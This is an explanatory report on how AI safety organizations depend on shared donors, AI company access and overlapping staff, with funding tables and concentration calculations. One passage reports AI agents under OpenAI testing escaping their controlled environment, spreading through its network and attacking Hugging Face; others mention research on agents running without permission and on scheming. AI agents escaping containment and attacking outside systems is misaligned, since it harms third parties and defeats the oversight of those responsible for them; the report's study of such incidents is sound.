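# Shared dependencies and single points of failure among AI safety organizations

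## AI safety organizations and what they depend on

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, public bodies and a few private firms that study, test or criticize advanced artificial intelligence, or try to reduce its risks. They focus mostly on the AI companies, or labs, that develop the most capable models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. Many safety organizations rely on the same donors, and several depend on the AI companies for access to unreleased models or for computing power. If a shared donor or supplier withdraws, many organizations may fail at the same time. Whoever controls something a critic needs may also influence what the critic publishes, intentionally or not.

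### Who does what

Evaluators are outside organizations that test an AI company's models or review its safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. It ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025, according to its *About Apollo*. SecureBio measures how much models could help someone do dangerous biology. It reports that all the frontier labs have cited its work in their risk policies or in the safety documents that accompany major releases.

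Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on ways to keep AI systems under control even when the systems try to subvert those controls. Epoch AI gathers data on AI trends and uses it to make forecasts. MATS is a training program that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers.

The Center for AI Safety does both research and public campaigning. In 2023 it organized a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which many prominent researchers signed. SaferAI grades AI companies on how they manage risk. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article on the field's finances, SaferAI covers twelve companies and sixty-five criteria.

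Grantmakers decide which projects to fund, with their own money or other donors'. The dominant one in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Grantmakers also fund one another's projects, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of these funders, warns that some money may be listed under more than one of them. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money for projects that are not charities themselves. Often these projects are legally part of the sponsor, so a small research group can employ people and accept gifts without founding its own charity.

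The UK and US governments have their own bodies that test companies' models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union's AI Office is a regulator. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described it as the first with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, due to begin on August 2, 2026.

These roles overlap considerably. For example, AISI also funds METR. The overlap is more complicated for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work. SecureBio built the test and published it with the Center for AI Safety, as AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* recounts. Part of the support came from the AI companies' own industry body through the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Open Philanthropy then recommended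 funding for a follow-up that compared models with teams of human experts. A reader who saw those names on separate documents could easily mistake them for unconnected sources, though these ties don't make the test a bad one.

### Why outside scrutiny matters

AI companies test their own models, and their staff know those models better than outsiders do, so the Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. But a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to conclude that it is safe. Outside review could reduce that conflict of interest, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), although assessors of every kind struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure.

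The public cannot do this checking itself. Before release, a model exists only on computers that its developer controls, and the few outsiders given access keep it confidential. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about such a model, and they discuss it by codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Apollo Research argues that an independent third party can review a company's sensitive material and report only the conclusion, making the company's claims more credible without disclosing the material. Because readers cannot repeat the work and have to trust the evaluator, the evaluator's donors, suppliers and friendships are of public interest.

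Nearly all of this testing happens because companies agree to it. METR lists fifteen reports on the abilities of particular models between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download.

A company's consent can determine what outside investigators get to examine, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took a week to notice. It then invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three researchers from the two organizations spent six days on its premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The Fortune journalist Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI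 agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited the inquiry to the attack itself, excluding the agents' earlier spread through its own network, and did not let the investigators use the internal model that was largely responsible. The investigators also lacked about a tenth of the agents' logs, which no longer existed.

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who contrasted the OpenAI incident with a plane crash, after which government investigators can compel evidence. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They wanted a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony.

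Illinois now requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has set up a process for writing audit standards and a public register of AI auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. At the federal level, OpenAI has endorsed a proposal for compulsory reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Even under such laws, much of the evidence comes from the companies. California's earlier transparency act, SB 53, leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain this reasoning in *Trust but Verify* and conclude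 that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

### Shared dependencies and common-cause failures

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators that draw on one fuel tank. The tank is a shared dependency, a resource that several users need and get from the same source. If water gets into the fuel, both generators stop. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which parts that were supposed to be separate fail from one cause. If the hospital has no other way to get fuel in time, the tank is also a single point of failure, a shared dependency whose loss would stop or badly damage everything that relies on it.

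A shared dependency may not be a single point of failure if there is a backup. When two generators draw fuel from one tank, a second tank, or a truck that can arrive within the hour, makes the first tank much less critical. Adding a third generator to the same pipe doesn't help if the fuel runs out. Similarly, it would be a mistake to count ten AI safety organizations with one donor as ten independent checks.

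Funding is the obvious shared dependency, and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 eliminated one source of it. Evaluators can become another shared dependency. Apollo Research points out that one outside group can pool expertise on scheming and share it with several developers, which is cheaper than building the same team inside each company. This arrangement makes sense while the field has few specialists, but one flawed test, or one evaluator's closure, would leave a gap in several companies' safety cases at the same time.

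Reserves matter as much as the number of donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives tax figures showing that Redwood Research's revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept working by drawing on its savings. The filing does not name the donors or explain the drop, and nonprofits can book a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, so the figures may exaggerate the change in funding. Even so, an organization without Redwood's savings would have had to close or find new money quickly. If other AI safety organizations had lost the same donor, they would all have been looking for money at the same time.

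### Fragility and influence

Fragility here means the danger that many organizations fail together. The generator example illustrates fragility but not influence, which arises because safety organizations have reason to keep donors and AI companies happy. Whoever controls a resource can shape what the organizations that depend on it say. They can veto plans outright, but people perhaps more often adjust their plans in advance, without being asked, to protect the relationship.

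The two harms can come apart. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI about $22.7 million, which Epoch AI's *Funders* records as general support, meaning money for the organization as a whole. A donor who gives on those terms has less hold over any one study than a donor who commissions it. Yet a single grant of that size is hard to replace, so a thoroughly hands-off donor can still be a fragile base. (Hopes of renewal may bring some influence back in, of course.)

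AI companies have let METR test their models repeatedly since 2023, which is fairly steady access by the standards of the field. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access for a joint study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. The companies had no right to approve the published study, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's staff wrote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies," and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. They sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the risk.

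METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing. METR's account is evidence of influence on process and tone, but not of any change to the main findings. It also shows that a supplier can affect a publication even if it is reliable and pays nothing.

Each harm needs its own remedy. Five new donors would make METR sturdier and leave its need for unreleased models exactly where it was.

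### Four kinds of independence

Calling an evaluator independent usually means that nobody with a stake in its findings funds it. METR applies this standard strictly, accepting no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and declining donations from frontier AI companies' employees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as they would in longer-established industries, and sets rules to contain the resulting conflict of interest. For example, pay may not depend on the result, and anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of its evaluation. METR's policy leaves it reliant on philanthropy, while Apollo's reduces that reliance but makes the companies it tests its customers.

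Operational independence is the ability to keep running without relying on someone else's legal entity, office, software or computers. Apollo gained some of it in January 2026, when it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The change also brought in outside investors, whom Apollo Research (2026) named. METR refuses money from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them. Tokens are the small units of text that models process, and ordinary customers pay for them by volume.

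Access independence would mean that an evaluator could examine what it needs without the company's permission. Hardly anyone outside government comes close to this for unreleased models. SecureBio (2026) had two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with a layer of biological content filters switched off for testing, which only OpenAI could have provided. Better testing may well increase this dependence. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore need to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Such an evaluator would see far more, but would also have more to lose if the company withdrew that access.

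Personal independence concerns careers, friendships and shareholdings. An organization can refuse all of a company's money and still employ people who used to work there or expect to one day. METR's founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes with the labs for staff, because judging their increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work there. *Trust but Verify*, a report on checking AI companies' claims, gives a sense of how small the field is. Its author notes list several moves made since the work was finished: one of the thirteen writers has gone to Anthropic and two to Coefficient Giving, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. These moves were disclosed and came after the work, so they are not evidence of bias in the report, but a rule about donations would not have covered any of them.

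## Grantmakers and the donors behind them

Money for AI safety often passes through two or three organizations before it reaches the people who do the work. Each of these organizations may be listed separately as a supporter, so a long list of supporters can represent only a few donors.

### From donor to organization

The largest stream of funding begins with Dustin Moskovitz, his wife, Cari Tuna, and their foundation, Good Ventures. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, Tuna said they chose not to hire their own foundation staff. They instead worked with GiveWell, which researches charities, to build a separate team that became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient investigates a project and recommends a grant, and Good Ventures usually pays. The same grant can therefore appear in both organizations' records. For example, Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant for Redwood Research's work with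 outside researchers as recommended by Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's former name. Adding up both sets of records would count that money twice.

Coefficient also advises other donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its 2025 giving at over $1 billion across all causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple behind Good Ventures.

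Some of the money then passes through another institution. Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million to RAND, a large American policy research organization, to be spent at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Matheny put part of it into a fund for research on emerging technology and security. A researcher paid from that fund could truthfully name RAND as the source without mentioning Moskovitz.

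METR also has ties to RAND through a shared project called Canary. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organization TED, committed about $38 million to Canary, including about $17 million for METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation among the donors, but not Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND was separate and is not evidence that any of that money went to METR. METR's predecessor did receive about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

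Independent donors are harder to count for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the main supporters. But Coefficient also funds the Georgetown center, according to its own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The center may have used other money for FAR.AI, but without checking, it can't be assumed to be a fourth independent funder. Even public money can be mixed with private money, since the US National Science Foundation runs its $10.9 million AI safety program in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

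Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives both directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks outside advisers, called recommenders, to read applications and allocate the money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who had served three rounds as a recommender, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn set up the fund largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he could talk to people without worrying that they were trying to raise money from him. This spreads the judgment among more people, but the money still comes from the same source. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, uses a similar process and draws its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

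Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for wealthy people, advises them on which grants to make, and runs its own funds. When an organization credits a Longview fund, readers still don't know who provided the money. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, gets its money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It mostly supports academic research, and much of its AI giving goes to useful applications and faster progress in AI rather than to safety.

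### Coefficient's share of the field

Estimates of how much AI safety funding comes from Coefficient differ widely, mainly because people divide by different totals.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the lowest published range, 30 to 40 percent of "all tracked funding from any source." Its numerator is $336 million since 2017, which implies a total between $840 million and $1.1 billion, but the article doesn't define which funding it tracked. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, traces the $336 million to an analysis on the forum LessWrong that covered grants up to 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also mistakenly gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes, which the LessWrong analysis put at about $2.8 billion.

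The $336 million figure is also badly out of date. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

Government and industry also pay for safety research, so Coefficient's share is larger when only philanthropic funding is counted. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding. He also guessed that groups Good Ventures would not support could get only about a quarter of that funding, which suggests that Good Ventures' share was closer to three-quarters.

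Coefficient's own figures suggest a lower share for the same year. In 2025 it estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about twenty times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security. That would make the AI total $450 million to $750 million in 2024, and Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 percent of it. This share may be too low, because Coefficient may have used a broad definition of AI safety and security for the total, or the $168 million may exclude some of its policy grants. The twentyfold comparison was also rough.

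The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has more recent estimates of what eleven grantmakers gave for AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The percentages below are shares of those totals.

| Grantmaker | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
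| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | 1% |
| Five smaller funds | about $20M | 3% | about $40M | 2% |

Coefficient's share falls even though its giving more than doubles. Most of the change comes from Longview and from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share is still about 65 percent in 2026.

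These figures are best guesses. The Longview figure, for example, assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Some money may appear in two rows, and the table omits governments, AI companies' own safety teams and donors who give without a grantmaker, such as those behind the Audacious Project. Coefficient's share of *all* spending on AI safety must therefore be lower, possibly much lower. But an independent nonprofit cannot apply for a company's internal research budget, so the philanthropic share matters more to the organizations in this field.

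A donor's share of funding across the field may also not reveal how much one organization depends on that donor. Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures money often got 80 percent of their funding from it.

### Effective funders at Epoch AI and METR

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, take each funder's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

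H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If one donor gives everything, H is 1. If four donors give a quarter each, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same H. If one of four donors gives 70 percent and the others give 10 percent each, H is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9. The grantmakers in the table amount to a little under two effective funders in 2025 and a little over two and a half in 2026.

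Epoch AI publishes enough detail to calculate H for its own funding. It lists donations of $70,000 or more since June 2022. Coefficient's nine grants total $47.8 million of the $50.1 million with stated amounts, or 95.6 percent. That share squared is 0.9136, and the squared shares of the other seven names, which together gave $2.2 million, add 0.0004. H is therefore 0.914, which means Epoch has about 1.09 effective funders. Combining Tallinn and SFF, which are listed separately, doesn't visibly change the result.

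Even without the October 2026 donations, Coefficient's share would be 93.5 percent and the effective number 1.14. Coefficient describes its latest support as a $68 million renewal over three years, and the $22.7 million that Epoch lists for October is almost exactly a third of that. If the rest arrives and the other donors give nothing more, Coefficient's share will rise to nearly 98 percent.

The calculation leaves out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences donation of undisclosed size and all contract income. Epoch has done paid or collaborative work with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the European AI Office and the UK government, among others, and says that most but not all of its funding comes from grants and donations. To reach two effective funders over the same period, it would need about $18 million more, in small amounts from many payers. A single large customer would help less, and if that customer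 were an AI company, Epoch would be replacing some of its dependence on a donor with dependence on a company whose models it measures.

METR has a much broader list of supporters. It names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds at Longview and the German organization Effektiv Spenden, and several individuals. It also receives money on SFF's recommendation and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It does not name Coefficient as a supporter. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly four times its part of the Audacious grant.

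METR does not publish how much each funder gives, so outsiders cannot calculate its effective number of funders. Its seventeen named supporters could give almost equal amounts, or one could provide most of the money. Some of them also appear on other organizations' lists, and a pooled fund can contain money from almost anyone. Still, an American foundation, a British government institute and a group of traders are unlikely to stop giving for the same reason, and that matters most for common-cause failure.

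METR has also chosen to limit its funding sources. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Barnes said METR would accept donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and if such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from AI company employees. Its success in raising money from large outside donors can also discourage small ones. One reader of the appeal suggested that small donors should give elsewhere, partly because of that success.

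### Redwood Research's revenue swing

Redwood's revenue fell to $22,060 in 2024, of which only $9,659 was donations. The fall looks less like a collapse when compared with the earlier tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9M | $2.3M | $11.6M |
| 2022 | $12.0M | $12.8M | $10.9M |
| 2023 | $10.0M | $12.6M | $8.3M |
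| 2024 | $0.02M | $2.9M | $6.5M |

Over the four years, Redwood took in $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million. Its funding came in large grants, including one from Open Philanthropy for $10.7 million over 18 months, which Redwood may have recorded all at once. Redwood may also have needed less new money because it had become much smaller. Its spending fell by about three-quarters between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 filing lists four technical staff who left that year.

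Grant timing probably explains much of the swing, but it can't explain all of it, because Redwood recorded no large new gift from anyone in 2024. A grantmaker could have declined to renew, or Redwood could have chosen not to ask. Redwood spent $2.9 million more than it received that year, yet its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. The other $1.1 million must reflect some adjustment outside ordinary revenue, so the $22,060 figure is a poor guide to Redwood's finances in 2024.

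Funding has since returned on a much larger scale. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood "runs on a $36m grant" from Coefficient. Coefficient says its staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so the $36 million may be about one year of that award.

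The new grant gives Redwood more money, but it also makes Redwood more fragile if spending rises to match, because its reserve would run out sooner. The $6.5 million it held at the end of 2024 would have lasted over two years at that year's rate of spending, but would last about ten weeks at $35 million a year. Redwood may spend less than the full amount each year and save the rest.

### How a dominant grantmaker shapes a field

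Coefficient can influence what exists in AI safety without telling any grantee what to conclude, most directly by starting organizations. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's hiring appeal of May 2026, describes how staff usually identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the project grow quickly. The gaps it lists include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized third-party auditors. The largest funder of outside scrutiny therefore also helps decide which new organizations will provide it. To make time for this work, Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals, which left founders with their own ideas fewer ways to seek funding.

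It also encourages existing grantees to bring it bigger plans, including larger budgets for computing and salaries. The extra capacity may be very useful, but an organization that triples in size on one donor's advice becomes harder for other donors to rescue.

Few people make these decisions. According to the hiring appeal, a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This means Coefficient can approve grants quickly. It approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. But it also means there are fewer chances to catch what one person misses.

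Other applicants have waited far longer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety project, who described six-month grant cycles with no contact in between. He wrote that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient declined his request for $1 million. He is not a neutral source, and Coefficient may have been right about the project, but its staff confirm that there is a queue. One commenter on the hiring appeal named five organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that could each use another $10 million, and asked why a grantmaker with so much money needed more staff to give it away. A Coefficient employee answered that some good groups were waiting because nobody had time to investigate them. Others had been funded too recently for another review, could not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient's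 standard, or wanted other donors.

SFF offers applicants a second chance, but its recommenders are also short of time. In 2024 and 2025, Mowshowitz worked many more hours than required and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb.

Grantees can also lose funding because a donor's preferences change. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several causes. By Todd's account these included many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could be sentient, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a network focused on clear reasoning and AI risk that grew up around LessWrong. Good Ventures said these causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, but Todd estimated that the groups that lost access had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did in SFF's next round.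 Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees it had surprised and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds and would consider more right-of-center AI policy work case by case.

While the limits were in force, applicants had to guess where they lay. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, and that the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy." He argued that this should not change what founders did, because other donors had millions available for such work and his team could find few proposals good enough to recommend. A critic replied that founders who expect Good Ventures to refuse them may never start a project. This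 disagreement is hard to settle from outside, because founders who were put off leave no applications to count and both accounts would predict a shortage of proposals.

The same critic's best guess was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances of funding. He gave no documented case, and he accepted that Open Philanthropy worked with its own critics. But applicants who believe such criticism is risky have a reason to keep quiet, whether or not they are right.

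### Coefficient's call for other funders

Coefficient says its own role is too large. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct for the two organizations' blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognize that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had already been paying for some of it.

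Its argument for more donors is partly political. A conservative think tank gains from having recognizably conservative funders, and a group working on European policy gains from European ones. Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees also want any single source to supply less than half of their money. A group already at that limit can accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. Coefficient has occasionally offered to match outside donations dollar for dollar, and it invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to ask about such offers. But if an outside donor leaves, a group at the limit must also turn down some Coefficient money to stay within it.

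New donors who come through Coefficient may add less independent judgment than one would expect from their number. Its partnerships team advised more than twenty individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and it builds lists of recommended grants for them. These donors make the field's finances sturdier because they could keep giving if Good Ventures stopped. But an error in Coefficient's research could lead them all to overlook the same organization. Donors who use Longview or SFF, or who investigate for themselves, provide a second opinion as well as money.

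Coefficient arguably became dominant because so few others were willing to pay. In the round that Todd described, SFF gave over $19 million, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still could not fill all the funding gaps. Coefficient staff say that money from other sources is scarcer than their own. If Coefficient gave less, its share of funding would fall without any organization gaining a new donor.

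*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay that argues for dividing Coefficient Giving, compares the grantmaker's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety has other funders, as the essay acknowledges. But a seller with one main customer still has to care about that customer's tastes, even if the customer would welcome competitors. Coefficient became so important because other donors were scarce, which is a good reason not to blame it, but its grantees are no less dependent on it.

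## Donations that come from AI company shares

A growing part of the money behind AI safety comes from shares in AI companies. Investors, founders and employees get richer when a company's valuation rises, and some of them give part of the gains to organizations that test or criticize that company. These organizations' budgets therefore depend on one industry's share prices, and their donors have a financial interest in what they find.

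### Early investors in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety," and has said he is open to improving it. A critic told him that an investment can look like an endorsement and can make it socially harder to criticize the company later. The critic also thought that Anthropic could probably have raised the money from venture capitalists anyway. If so, Tallinn's investment did little to speed Anthropic up, but it also gave him a conflict of interest that wasn't necessary for the company to survive.

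Moskovitz has said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," according to a New York Times report excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake was worth billions of dollars when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer removed the couple's personal gain, but it probably tied charitable budgets more closely to Anthropic's share price, because a nonprofit now holds the whole stake.

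In September, Kevin Bass (kevinnbass, 2026) claimed on X that the Good Ventures Foundation held over $7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million in early 2025, and that this was most of its portfolio. The spokesman confirmed that the couple gave a very valuable stake to a nonprofit, but not that the nonprofit was Good Ventures or that the stake was worth $7 billion.

The tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* doesn't show whether Good Ventures received the shares, because the latest return covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The foundation then had total assets of $7.94 billion. If it did receive the shares, the following year's return should list them. Bass's figures imply that the stake grew about fifteenfold. Anthropic's valuation grew by nearly the same factor, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $965 billion in its last funding round before the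 listing, so his $7 billion may be an estimate scaled up from the older figure.

Bass's conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" goes well beyond the evidence. He based it on his view that Good Ventures funds the organizations that fund METR, but METR accepts no money from AI companies and does not name Coefficient among its supporters. METR does have an indirect link of unknown size to Anthropic's share price through Tallinn, who funds grants that SFF recommends.

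### From a share to a grant

An employee's shares can't pay a researcher's salary until someone sells them. Before Anthropic's listing, employees could sell only on occasions such as an offer of about $6 billion for their shares in early 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated October 26. On November 18 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). Trading began the next day.

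Reports of the company's value since then conflict. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put it at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and "closer to" $1 trillion by November 28. Faisal gives a closing share price of $87.64 on November 23, which implies more than $1.5 trillion. Either the price fell sharply that week or the two reports count shares differently. OpenAI was still planning its listing in October.

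When a company lists its shares, employees and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, so that many sales at once don't push down the price. Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 set a series of earliest dates for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A safety organization that hires now in the hope of these gifts is therefore relying on what the shares will be worth several months from now.

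Once the lock-up ends, many donors will probably use a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a charity, which takes ownership of the shares and can sell them without paying tax on the gain. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which organizations should receive the money. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy. A donor cannot take the money back, but American law sets no deadline for passing it on. A large gift may therefore not reach any working charity for years.

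Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that he expects people in AI to give quickly, which would benefit his company. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects more urgency than in earlier waves of wealth, though he finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." Many donors may then leave much of the choice of recipients to Coefficient or Longview.

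### How firm the pledges are

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. The pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes its value by about $1.35 billion. But the founders are not legally bound to give anything. Faisal reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients undecided.

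Anthropic itself has promised 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. When it announced the fund on October 18, the plan still needed stockholders' approval and included possible further steps of 2 percent, according to *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. Faisal reports that Anthropic has since put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $74 billion on November 23. This is a much firmer commitment than a founder's promise, but Anthropic wholly owns the company that serves as the fund (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), so the shares have not passed to an independent foundation.

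The Public Benefit Fund may also do little for outside safety organizations. Anthropic told Olson that much of its safety research would continue inside the company, and it named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. It also ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political giving, so the fund might be unable to pay for some of the work of a group that campaigns for binding limits on AI companies, even if the fund's managers admired the group.

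Anthropic matches employees' donations with a special class of shares. It matched early hires' donations three to one, so an early hire who gave $1 million in shares would have sent $4 million to charity. Anthropic says about half of its employees take part. The match comes at other shareholders' expense because it creates or gives up shares that would otherwise be theirs. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a large non-cash expense for charitable giving before it went public.

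The OpenAI Foundation already owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on anyone's promise to donate. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI raised money at a valuation of about $850 billion in early 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation also controls OpenAI through its power to appoint the board, so an evaluator that takes its money has a much closer tie to a company it may have to test than one that takes a gift from a junior employee.

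| Source | Size | Commitment | Who chooses recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders | $112B at the listing price | Revocable pledges | Each founder |
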